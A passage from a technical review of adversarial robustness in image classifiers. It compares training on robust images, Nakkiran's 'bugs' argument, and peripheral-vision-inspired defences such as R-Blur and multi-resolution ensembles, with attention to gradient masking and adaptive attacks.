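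| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |

Augmentation raised ordinary accuracy by only 4 points but more than doubled accuracy under attack. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues got 18.93% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the 21.85% in the original table. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, accuracy was 14.35% under the gradient attack and 12.37% under AutoAttack, so useless gradients can't have inflated the first figure by much. Li and colleagues regard these results as evidence of a false sense of robustness. But a network trained on ordinary photographs gets about 0% at the same L2 budget, so the robust images did give some real protection at the attack sizes for which Ilyas and colleagues claimed it. That protection is much weaker than what adversarial training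 provides.

Li and colleagues also tried self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from pictures without labels. It might fill in hidden patches, remove added noise, or learn to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same. A simple final layer then learns the labels. With robust images, networks trained in these ways kept almost no accuracy under AutoAttack, and the worst, the one that compared altered copies, kept 0.23%. The drop from labelled training was small in absolute terms, though, because a network trained with labels on the same images kept only 3.52%. (These images came from a network trained against L-infinity attacks, whereas those in the augmentation test came from one trained against L2 attacks.)

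The self-supervised networks could still learn what the pictures show. Li and colleagues divided each network's accuracy after training on robust images by its accuracy after training on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any learning method was 0.79 for robust images and 0.31 for standard images. So robust images contain information about the class that very different learning methods can use, whereas the information in standard images is useful mainly to networks trained with labels.

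*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap in recent work between adversarially trained networks and networks trained on robust images. Under attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 61.6% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, and one trained on robust images classified 2.0% correctly. Training included flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, so a lack of augmentation can't explain the failure. An attack using 100 steps of projected gradient descent was enough to cause it, without AutoAttack.

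With a smaller budget of 3/255, the ordinary network got 3.7% of images right, the network trained on robust images 42.2%, and the adversarially trained network 83.2%. If accuracy falls in a straight line between the budgets that Crawford and colleagues tested, an attacker needs about one and a half brightness steps to bring the ordinary network down to 50%, about two and a half for the network trained on robust images, and about ten for the adversarially trained one. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the ordinary network got 4.0% right with a budget of 8/255, the network trained on robust images 12.7%, and the adversarially trained one 63.2%.

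### Attacks that use no feature of the data

The robust dataset was meant to make networks robust by removing brittle features, such as the camera grain in the earlier example. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that networks can be vulnerable for other reasons as well, so even a dataset with every brittle feature removed could still produce a fragile network.

He reasoned that an ordinary attack which turns a dog into a plane might add some real evidence of planes, such as a bluish tint. To avoid this, he trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights and looked for changes that fool the attacked network $f$ but none of the others, $f_i$:

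$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; L(f,\,x+\delta,\,y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb{E}_i\bigl[L(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,y)\bigr]$$

The first term rewards a change that makes $f$ output the wrong label, and the second rewards one that keeps the other networks' outputs correct. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, these attacks made $f$ output the intended wrong label 98.6% of the time. They made a newly trained network output the intended wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks.

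Nakkiran then repeated Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, in which a network learns from attacked pictures labelled with the wrong class. With ordinary attacks, the new network got 23.7% of normal test pictures right, so the changes had taught it something about the real classes. With his attacks, it got 2.5% right, well below chance, and mostly applied the wrong labels it had been taught. His changes fooled the first network but contained nothing another network could use. He calls such adversarial examples bugs because they exploit faults in one particular network.

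Nakkiran also constructed a task that has no brittle features. The pictures are all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1, a little random noise in each pixel and 10% of the labels wrong. A classifier that uses overall brightness still works when every pixel changes by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such pictures. It was robust after one pass through the training set, but by the time it fitted 99.9% of the pictures, a change of 0.01 was enough to make it misclassify almost every test picture. To fit the wrong labels, the network has to give nearly identical pictures opposite labels, so its scores must change very steeply.

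In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept all this. They say they never meant to claim that the dataset is the only cause. They argue that fixing bugs won't make networks robust as long as the data contain useful but brittle features. They add that the black and white pictures cause no trouble if the labels are clean and the network doesn't overfit. The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, and they still differ on how much each cause contributes.

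Engstrom and colleagues also argue that whether standard training produces a vulnerable network depends on the dataset, because networks trained on the robust images generalise robustly. The later measurements weaken this argument. Changing only the data makes a network less vulnerable, but no one has yet removed most of the vulnerability that way.

### Brittle features come back

Bugs might account for the gap between the robust dataset and adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues tested this with a measure based on Nakkiran's idea. They trained four more copies of the attacked network in the same way, from different starting weights, and averaged their outputs. For a photograph $x$ and its attacked version $x_{\text{adv}}$, the measure is

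$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\bigl(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\bigr)}{\rho}$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the average output of the copies, and $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero if two lists of class probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The divisor $\rho$ is the typical distance between unaltered pictures of the two classes. Suppose the typical distance between dogs and frogs is 0.8. If an attack on a dog moves the copies' output by 0.76, the measure is 0.95, and the output has changed almost as much as it typically differs between a dog and a frog. If the attack moves their output by 0.04, the measure is 0.05 and the attack has found a bug.

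As a check, they randomly flipped, cropped and recoloured attacked pictures. Afterwards, 95% of pictures from ordinary attacks still got the wrong label the attacker had chosen, while 86% of those made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label. Training on flipped and cropped pictures might remove some of these bugs, which may also help to explain why augmentation mattered so much to Li and colleagues, but neither group tested this.

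Part of the dispute over bugs and features is about the size of the attack. Small attacks mostly exploit bugs, while larger ones mostly change features that the copies share. When Crawford and colleagues attacked an ordinary network with a budget of 1/255, 64% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255.

The two weaknesses also have different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that makes a network's loss less sensitive to small changes in its *weights*. At 3/255, it cut the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 from 40% to 16%. But it didn't make the shared features harder to change. An attacker still needed about 3.3 brightness steps on average, compared with 13 for an adversarially trained network.

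A network trained on the robust dataset still learned brittle features that its copies shared, though the robust images were meant to keep such features out. At 8/255, where the network got only 2.0% right, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. If bugs explained the dataset's failure, the attacks should have scored near zero.

For a second test, Crawford and colleagues ran feature inversion on the network trained on robust images. They started from photographs, as in the original recipe, and the results mostly looked like those photographs, much as standard images do. The new network had learned from recognisable robust images, but inverting it did not produce any. They judged this by eye from sample pictures, so it would be worth measuring. The result suggests that the new network represents pictures more like an ordinary network than like the robust one used to make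 its training images.

Crawford and colleagues explain this by saying that a dataset doesn't determine the features a network learns from it. An argument that Nakkiran makes in passing shows why. For any robust feature $f$, he notes, there is a brittle one that gives the same values on all the data. Let $f$ measure furriness, and let $u$ measure some faint pattern that is absent from every training picture. Then

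$$f'(x)=f(x)+100\,u(x)$$

equals $f(x)$ on the whole training set, and ordinary training has no reason to prefer one to the other. An attacker who adds enough of the pattern to raise $u$ by 0.02 changes $f'$ by 2 and leaves $f$ alone. Adversarial training does distinguish them, because it tests the network on pictures *around* each photograph as well as on the photograph itself.

On this view, Li and colleagues were wrong to conclude from the gap that robust features alone are not enough and that the rest of the vulnerability comes from the model. Crawford and colleagues reply that the network never learned the robust features. Their measure can't fully settle this, because copies with the same architecture might share a weakness that comes from the architecture and has no corresponding pattern in the images. They also acknowledge that the measure depends on different training runs producing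 similar classifiers. But if they are right about the inversions, missing robust features are the better explanation.

### What the images pass on

A network trained on robust images learns what the classes look like and gains some resistance to small attacks, but the theory of brittle features predicts more resistance. In the example with furriness and camera grain, using random photographs as seeds would leave the average grain at zero for both labels, so the simple learner would give grain no weight and attacks on grain wouldn't affect it. A deep network trained on a limited number of pictures evidently behaves differently. It doesn't need the leftover detail to classify the images, but it can still be sensitive to it.

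This matters for the peripheral hypothesis, which depends on a network discarding detail. Robust images still contain fine detail left by the seed and the optimiser, which the new network receives at full resolution. A network trained on only one version of each robust image has little opportunity to learn to ignore that detail. A closer test of Harrington and Deza's conjecture would train a network on many robust images of the same photograph, each made from a new seed, so that the detail changed while the label stayed the same.

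The results also don't show that the scrambled look causes the robustness that networks gain from training on robust images. Robust images differ from photographs in how they look, in which brittle patterns still predict the label, and in having been matched to a robust network's features. Comparing robust images with standard images doesn't isolate the effect of the look either, because the two differ in all three ways.

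There is good reason to think that the images' appearance alone can't be the cause. Nakkiran points out that the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues implies that someone could alter every CIFAR-10 training photograph invisibly, leave all the labels correct, and still produce a network that gives a chosen wrong label 43.7% of the time. If so, two training sets that look the same to a person can produce very different networks.

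Researchers could use the same trick to provide the missing control, by adding to each image in a robust set a faint pattern typical of its class, too weak for a person to notice. The images would look as scrambled as before. If a network trained on them was no longer resistant to attack, the original resistance must have come from the absence of brittle patterns, not from the scrambling. A second set could leave out the brittle patterns but look less scrambled, perhaps by using inversions of robust CLIP, which preserve more of the original's structure. If training on those images made a network just as resistant, the scrambled look would be a side effect of how robust images are made.

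## Whether discarding peripheral detail makes a network robust

Robust images are at best an indirect stand-in for peripheral vision. A more direct test of the robustness claim is to build some form of peripheral processing into a network, train it and attack it. Several groups have done this, but they discarded peripheral detail in different ways, and some of their attacks were too weak to show whether this improved robustness.

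### Four ways to discard detail

Most of the methods start from a fixation point, the place in the picture where a simulated eye is looking. Suppose the eye is looking at a dog's nose, and one of the dog's ears is some distance away:

- Cropping cuts away everything beyond a certain distance from the nose, including the ear.
- Blurring keeps the ear in place but makes it less sharp, and perhaps less colourful, the farther it is from the nose.
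- Texture replacement swaps each region around the nose for a new patch with the same summary statistics. The ear stays sharp but may end up in the wrong place, as in crowding.
- Response matching changes the training instead of the picture. The trainer rewards the network for responding in the same way to a sharp view of the dog and a peripheral view of it, so the network learns to ignore the differences.

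Cropping fits the peripheral hypothesis badly, because people use their peripheral vision. Most of the published experiments use blurring, which imitates the loss of acuity but leaves every part where it was, so it tests reliance on coarse detail at least as much as the peripheral hypothesis. Texture replacement and response matching fit much better. Texture replacement discards positions, which the appearance claim depends on, and response matching comes closest to Wallis's phrase about learning to ignore some changes.

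It also matters when the detail is removed. Harrington and Deza conjecture that peripheral views during learning protect a person who later looks straight at an object. Most of the networks below process the picture during classification as well as training. If such a network resists attack, the processing may have removed part of the attack, and the network may have learned nothing that would protect it on a sharp picture.

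### When the attack is too weak

In 2015 Yan Luo and colleagues proposed cropping as a defence. To test it, they attacked the whole picture, then cropped it around the main object and gave the crop to the network. Shah, Kashaf and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, consider the reported gain suspect because the attack did not account for the cropping. An attacker who knew about the cropping would look for changes that still work after it.

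The same problem can arise with blurring. Suppose a blur averages two neighbouring pixels, and an attacker may change each by two brightness steps. The blur seems to protect the network if the attacker raises one pixel and lowers the other, because the changes cancel, but raising both pixels raises the average by the full two steps. An attacker who computes the gradient through the blur will discover this. An attack designed with full knowledge of a defence is called an adaptive attack.

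Random fixation points cause a different difficulty, because they make the attacker's gradient noisy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising a pixel's value helps the attacker on average, with a gradient of 1, but that the gradient varies between fixations with a standard deviation of 5. From a single fixation, the attacker gets the right direction for that pixel only about 58% of the time. Averaging the gradient over 100 random fixations raises this to about 98%. Researchers call this method "expectation over transformation". Without it, a network may withstand an attack only because the attacker's gradient was too noisy.

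Averaging a network's scores over several views can also make it look more robust in testing than it is. If the right class leads by 2 in each of five views, an attack computed for the central view alone might change that view's lead to −3 and leave the others unchanged. The average lead is still 1, so the network answers correctly. An attack computed for the average could make the network answer wrongly by lowering each lead by only a little more than 2.

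Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, call the general problem gradient masking. The gradient at a picture doesn't usefully point towards the nearest adversarial example, so the attacker's usual method misses examples that do exist. The overconfident networks that Croce and Hein examined had the same problem for a different reason.

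### Sampling a picture as the retina does

The retina's colour-sensitive cells, the cones, are packed most densely at the centre of gaze. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues (2020) imitated this by sampling each picture more densely near a fixation point than farther away, which enlarges the centre and squeezes the edges. They trained ResNets on pictures resampled around random fixation points. To classify a picture, they averaged the network's scores over the same five fixation points each time, the centre and four near the corners.

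A second design imitates the range of scales at which V1 cells work. It takes four square crops around each fixation point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, and resizes them all to 40 by 40. The smallest crop keeps its fine detail, and the largest gives a coarse view of the surroundings. A separate branch of the network processes each crop.

Both designs helped against small attacks. Across many versions of projected gradient descent, they raised accuracy by 0 to 30 percentage points over the best comparison network for L-infinity budgets up to 0.02, or about five brightness steps. They made no significant difference against larger attacks. On CIFAR-10, both did worse than adversarial training, and accuracy was near zero by a budget of 0.05. Retinal sampling did not reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures, and on the full ImageNet it raised accuracy from 61.3% to 62.9%, whereas the four-crop design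 lowered it to 56.3%.

Vuyyuru and colleagues tested which part of the processing mattered. A network that classified plain crops around the five points did consistently worse under attack than the one with retinal sampling, so looking at several places isn't enough. Shrinking and enlarging each crop evenly made the network do even worse. By elimination, they credit the uneven sampling and speculate that it leads the network to use larger features. In the four-crop design, blurring alone improved robustness only slightly, and using only the largest, coarsest crop improved it somewhat more.

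These attacks did account for the processing. Vuyyuru and colleagues passed the gradient through the resampling and kept the fixation points constant, so there was no randomness to average out. Raising the number of attack steps to 1,000 barely lowered accuracy, and attacks using the true gradient worked better than attacks using an approximation. An attack with no limit on its size reduced accuracy to zero, as expected.

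The gain seems to depend on how hard the classification task is. Vuyyuru and colleagues ran most of their tests on ten visually distinct ImageNet classes. Shah and colleagues later tried retinal sampling with all 1,000 classes, on a different ResNet. Judging from the differences they report, that network's accuracy was about 8% under an attack of half a brightness step and practically zero at one step.

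### Texture statistics inside a network

The closest published test of texture replacement is Gant, Banburski and Deza (2021), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of a Foveated Texture Transform Module*. They added a module to VGG-11, an ordinary object classifier, that synthesises local texture within regions laid out around a fixation point. It changes the network's internal activity rather than the picture. They trained ten copies from different random starting weights on 20 classes of scenes, and ten on 20 classes of objects. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent at several stages of training.

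The module significantly improved robustness for scenes, especially at the stage when the networks did best on pictures not used in training. For objects it made no statistically significant difference. This fits poorly with the peripheral hypothesis, because the robust images that prompted it show animals, which are objects. The module could still have an effect on objects that is too small to detect with ten copies. The result for scenes is valid only if the module passes a useful gradient to the attacker, because projected gradient descent relies on one.

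Texture replacement may also do little for robustness. The camera grain in the earlier example is a texture. A blur would remove it, but a patch synthesised to match the local statistics should have about as much fine grain as the original. If grain predicts "dog" in the photographs, it still predicts "dog" in the synthesised versions. Texture replacement destroys only the brittle features that depend on the exact position of a pattern. No one knows what share of brittle features that is, so we can't tell from the theory whether the method should work.

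### R-Blur

Shah and colleagues ran the most thorough test of blurring. They hypothesise that people resist attack partly because they constantly receive blurred and faded input from the periphery, which teaches them to ignore fine patterns. Their method, R-Blur (short for retina blur), processes each picture before the network receives it:

1. Add random noise to every pixel value, with a standard deviation of 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, to imitate the irregular firing of the eye's light-sensitive cells.
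2. Choose a fixation point $(x_f, y_f)$ and compute how far each pixel is from it, as a fraction of the picture's width $W$:

$$e=\frac{\max\bigl(|x-x_f|,\;|y-y_f|\bigr)}{W}$$

3. Estimate two kinds of acuity for each pixel. Colour acuity, $D_C$, is highest at the fixation point and falls with distance, like that of the cones. Grey acuity, $D_R$, is low at the fixation point and rises to at most 0.12 farther out, like that of the rods, which don't register colour.
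4. Make a colour copy and a grey copy of the picture, and blur each more strongly where its acuity $D$ is lower. The width of the blur, as a standard deviation, is

$$\sigma = 0.05\,W\,(1-D)$$

5. Mix the two blurred copies, $v_C$ and $v_R$, in proportion to their acuities:

$$v=\frac{D_C\,v_C+D_R\,v_R}{D_C+D_R}$$

Taking the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances in step 2 gives square rings around the fixation point, which a computer can process faster than circular ones. For the same reason, Shah and colleagues group pixels of similar acuity and blur all the pixels in a group by the same amount.

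In a picture 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 0.5 gives a blur of 5.6 pixels. The strongest blur, 10.9 pixels, leaves stripes that repeat every 64 pixels with a little over half their contrast, and stripes that repeat every 16 pixels with about a ten-thousandth. A pixel with a colour acuity of 0.03 and a grey acuity of 0.12 ends up one fifth colour and four fifths grey.

During training, Shah and colleagues assigned one random fixation point to each group of 32 pictures, so the network received the same photograph with different parts in focus on different passes. This is a weak form of response matching, because it trains the network to give those versions the same label without requiring the same internal response. To classify a picture, they averaged the network's scores from five fixation points that a model of human gaze had chosen.

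They compared R-Blur with several alternatives on ImageNet. One of these was VOneBlock, the imitation of V1 that VOneAlexNet also uses. The column for attacks gives the average over several budgets:

| Network | Unaltered photographs | Under attack | Ordinary corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 70.3% | 0.1% | 33.6% |
| Retinal sampling | 67.7% | 2.2% | 32.5% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 11.9% | 35.8% |
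| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% | 34.2% |

R-Blur gave more protection than the other methods that imitate biology, but less than half as much as adversarial training. Both methods reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs by about the same amount. R-Blur did best on ordinary corruptions such as snow, fog and compression, where adversarial training barely helped. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that R-Blur's robustness is more general.

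The protection also weakened quickly as the attacks got stronger. On ImageNet, R-Blur's accuracy was 35% with an L-infinity budget of half a brightness step, 18% at one step and 2% at two. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, it was 30%, about the same as Ilyas and colleagues got by training on noise-seeded robust images and less than half of what they got with adversarial training.

### Whether R-Blur masks its gradients

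Shah and colleagues removed the randomness before attacking by drawing the noise once and using it for every test picture, so the attacker didn't have to guess it. Increasing the attack from 25 steps to 50 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, and averaging ten gradients at each step made no difference. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by at most 3 points more than their usual attack did. When the attack ignored R-Blur in computing the gradient, accuracy rose to 52%, from about 19% with the full gradient, so the gradient through R-Blur carries information useful to the attack.

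They also argue that R-Blur can't hide its gradients because its blurring and colour loss are smooth, fixed operations. But *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports severe gradient masking in networks that are differentiable throughout. The AutoAttack tests are better evidence because one of AutoAttack's four attacks uses no gradients.

A real attacker might also try to steer the simulated gaze to an unhelpful place. Shah and colleagues didn't test this, because they chose the fixation points from the unattacked picture and kept them there. But five preset points worked as well as the gaze model, so a user could prevent such steering by using preset points.

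They also used randomized smoothing, described earlier, to compute guarantees that don't depend on a particular attack. This took 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, and the guarantees hold with at least 99.9% confidence. On 200 pictures from each of two collections, the guaranteed accuracy for L2 changes of about 0.5 and 1.0 was close to the accuracy under attack. The guarantees apply to the version that averages over noisy copies, not to a single pass through the network. Even so, R-Blur's modest robustness seems real.

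### What makes R-Blur work

The larger doubt is whether the robustness comes from imitating the periphery. Shah and colleagues removed or replaced parts of R-Blur and attacked the resulting networks with a budget of two brightness steps, using ten classes of everyday objects:

| Version | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Full R-Blur | 44% |
| Without the loss of colour | 43% |
| With one central fixation point instead of five | 34% |
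| Without blur | 17% |
| Without noise | 11% |
| Noise and the same blur everywhere | 36% |
| Noise alone | 30% |
| The same blur everywhere, without noise | 5% |

Removing the noise reduced robustness the most, and the noise does not depend on eccentricity. On the full ImageNet collection, a network trained with noise alone classified 34% of images correctly under perturbations of half a brightness step, compared with 35% for R-Blur. The blur mattered more at one step, where the network trained with noise alone got 10% right and R-Blur got 18%.

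Noise helps only against small attacks because it is spread over every direction. In a picture of 150,000 values, noise with a standard deviation of 0.125 has a total L2 size of about 48, far more than any attack here, but it typically moves the picture by only 0.125 along the one direction that an attacker would choose. An attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 moves the picture four times as far in that direction, and one with a budget of 2 moves it sixteen times as far. A network that has learned to tolerate the noise has little experience of changes this large along a single direction.

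The table also casts doubt on the benefit of blurring *more* with distance. Full R-Blur did 8 points better than noise with the same blur everywhere, but it averages over five views. With a single fixation point its accuracy was 34%, no better than the 36% for even blurring. The advantage may therefore come from averaging the views. (The parts also interact in ways that are hard to explain. R-Blur without blur did worse than noise alone, although it contains the same noise.)

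Without noise, R-Blur did better than strong uniform blurring, 11% to 5%, so varying the blur may help a little. These results are evidence that losing sharpness gives some protection. But all these networks keep the parts of a picture in place, so the results provide no evidence about the effect of losing positions.

### Several resolutions at once

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence, inspired by eye movements, that seemed for a while to match adversarial training. The eye makes tiny involuntary jumps even when a person looks steadily at something, and larger ones that bring an object into sharper or blurrier parts of the visual field. A person therefore recognises an object from a stream of different views, while a network usually gets one sharp, still picture.

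To imitate this, they made four copies of each CIFAR picture, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and enlarged the smaller ones to the original size. They added noise to each copy, shifted it by up to three pixels, and slightly changed its contrast and colour. The network received all four copies together, so every part of the picture appeared both sharp and blurred, with no fixation point.

The other half of the defence uses the network's earlier layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, its middle layers often still respond as they would to a dog. They trained a small classifier on each layer and combined the results with a rule called CrossMax. It rescales the scores, then takes a middling one for each class, such as the third highest across the layers, so that an attacker can't succeed by fooling one layer completely.

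They reported that their networks, which had no adversarial training, reached 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. By their comparisons, the best adversarially trained networks as of August 2024 scored about 73% and 43%.

Zhang and colleagues found severe gradient masking. When they plotted the network's loss around a picture, it was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they switched off the randomness. They also tested the attack itself by retraining the last layer so that every picture had an adversarial example close by, then checking whether the original attack could find it. The attack found it only 60% of the time.

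CrossMax caused much of the trouble. Suppose five layers give "cat" scores of −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5, and the rule takes the third highest. The gradient then passes only through the layer that scored −3. As soon as the attacker pushes that score above −2, a different layer becomes third, and the attacker has to start again with that one. If the rule took the average, the attacker could push all five at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed their attacks on a version of the network that averages the layers, and then used the altered pictures against the real one. They added further improvements in turn:

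| Attack, L-infinity budget 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on the averaging version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

A second attack, which started with a larger perturbation budget and shrank it to the permitted size, gave similar results. Combining both attacks left 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. These figures come from 100 test pictures, so each could be off by several points, but that error is far too small to explain the fall from 62% to 11%. AutoAttack worked well on the networks trained on robust images, but it is clearly not enough to test a defence that relies on randomness.

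The first version of this evaluation reported almost no robustness, but its attack exceeded the limit on how much a picture could be changed. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's result instead of the original picture. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the changes could reach 160 brightness steps instead of 8. The figures above come from the corrected version. Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger network that used all 54 layers, which is still less than half the original claim.

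Fort also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures of the network, because they change what people see. At a lecture, he showed an attacked picture of a house that the network had labelled "road", and most of the audience agreed with the network. But the audience chose from a short list of classes and judged only two pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of the changes in their own attacked pictures resembled the new class.

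Fort and Lakshminarayanan expected that a network whose attacks look meaningful to people would also be robust. An attack on their network that starts from a blank picture and aims at "cat" does produce something with the features of a cat, but the network is not very robust. Processing a picture at several resolutions can apparently make a network's images recognisable without making the network nearly as robust as adversarial training would.

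### Newer networks

One recent approach imitates how sight develops instead of how the eye is laid out. Newborns have blurred vision with weak contrast and colour, and their vision improves as they grow. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses measurements of this development to set the order in which a network receives its training pictures. It reports that networks trained this way rely more on shape than any previously reported, and better resist both ordinary corruptions and adversarial attacks.

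This curriculum follows the order of events in Harrington and Deza's conjecture more closely than R-Blur does, because the network sees degraded images while learning and works on sharp ones later. But an infant's early vision is blurred everywhere, including at the centre of gaze, so a benefit from this training would support the coarse-detail account as much as the peripheral one. The size of the benefit against an adaptive attack also matters, since a curriculum could change the scale of the network's scores and so weaken the gradient.

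*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, whose inversions were discussed earlier, also measures robustness. Its network encodes each image patch at three scales, then selects which patches to process. On 100 ImageNet classes, average accuracy across twelve attacks was 33.3% for the version with a target of selecting half the patches and 26.3% for the standard DeiT-S. Neither network was adversarially trained.

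The selection step makes part of this gain hard to interpret. The network keeps or drops each patch according to which of two numbers is larger, and a very small change to the picture usually doesn't change that choice. The choice therefore gives an attacker no gradient to follow unless the attacker substitutes a smoother rule. The version that keeps every patch avoids this problem and still got 32.5%, so most of the improvement comes from the three scales. The version that selected the fewest patches got 45.9%, which is the most important result to test with an adaptive attack. Averaging over attacks also overstates robustness, because a real attacker would use whichever one works best.

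The paper acknowledges that its network processes every part of the picture at the same three scales, and that detail does not decrease with distance from a fixation point. The network is therefore closer to the multi-resolution defence than to peripheral vision.

COCO-Periph, the collection by Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, uses a much better model of the periphery, based on texture statistics. Training on it made networks slightly more tolerant of ordinary corruptions, but that is weak evidence that they would resist attacks. In the ImageNet comparison by Shah and colleagues, the adversarially trained network did best under attack but performed nearly the same as the ordinary one on corruptions.

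### The missing test

None of these studies trains a network on pictures like the ones Harrington and Deza showed to their observers. Harrington and Deza didn't either, because texforms take too long to render. At one minute each, rendering a single texform of each of 100,000 photographs would keep one computer busy for about 69 days, and testing the conjecture would require several versions of every photograph. No one seems to have published this test since. Faster methods exist, including the kind of texture module that Gant and colleagues used, so rendering time is no longer a decisive obstacle.

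The simplest design would train one network on photographs mixed with several texforms of each, made from different seeds, and then attack it on sharp photographs with no processing at all. Any robustness would then have to come from what the network had learned. A stricter design would add response matching to the loss:

$$L(\theta;\,x,\,y)+\lambda\,\bigl\|g(x)-g(\hat x_k)\bigr\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat x_k$ is one of the texforms of the photograph $x$, $g$ gives the penultimate-layer features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the feature-matching term. The first term is necessary because a network could satisfy the second by producing the same features for every picture.

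Response matching might still fail against an attacker. If $g$ were a simple weighted sum, the second term would be zero once none of the differences between a photograph and its texforms changed the sum. The attacker could still exploit any direction those differences didn't cover. Fresh seeds at each training step would cover more directions, but, as with random noise, the network might be trained too little on the worst ones.

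To show that the loss of positions matters, the experiment would need comparison networks trained on blurred photographs and on noisy ones, with the blur and noise as visible as the changes in the texforms. All the networks should get the same amount of added noise, since noise accounted for so much of R-Blur's robustness. If the peripheral hypothesis is right, the texform network should withstand larger attacks than the others. If training on blurred photographs protected a network just as well, reliance on coarse detail would be enough to explain the gain.

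Researchers could also use the same networks to test the appearance claim by running feature inversion on each one from noise seeds, without an image prior. If the peripheral hypothesis is right, inverting the texform network should produce an animal with sharp but misplaced parts, much like a robust image, while inverting the blur network should produce a soft outline covered in static. The inversions of the patch-selecting transformer can't replace this test, because that network has no peripheral loss and its inversions relied on an image prior.
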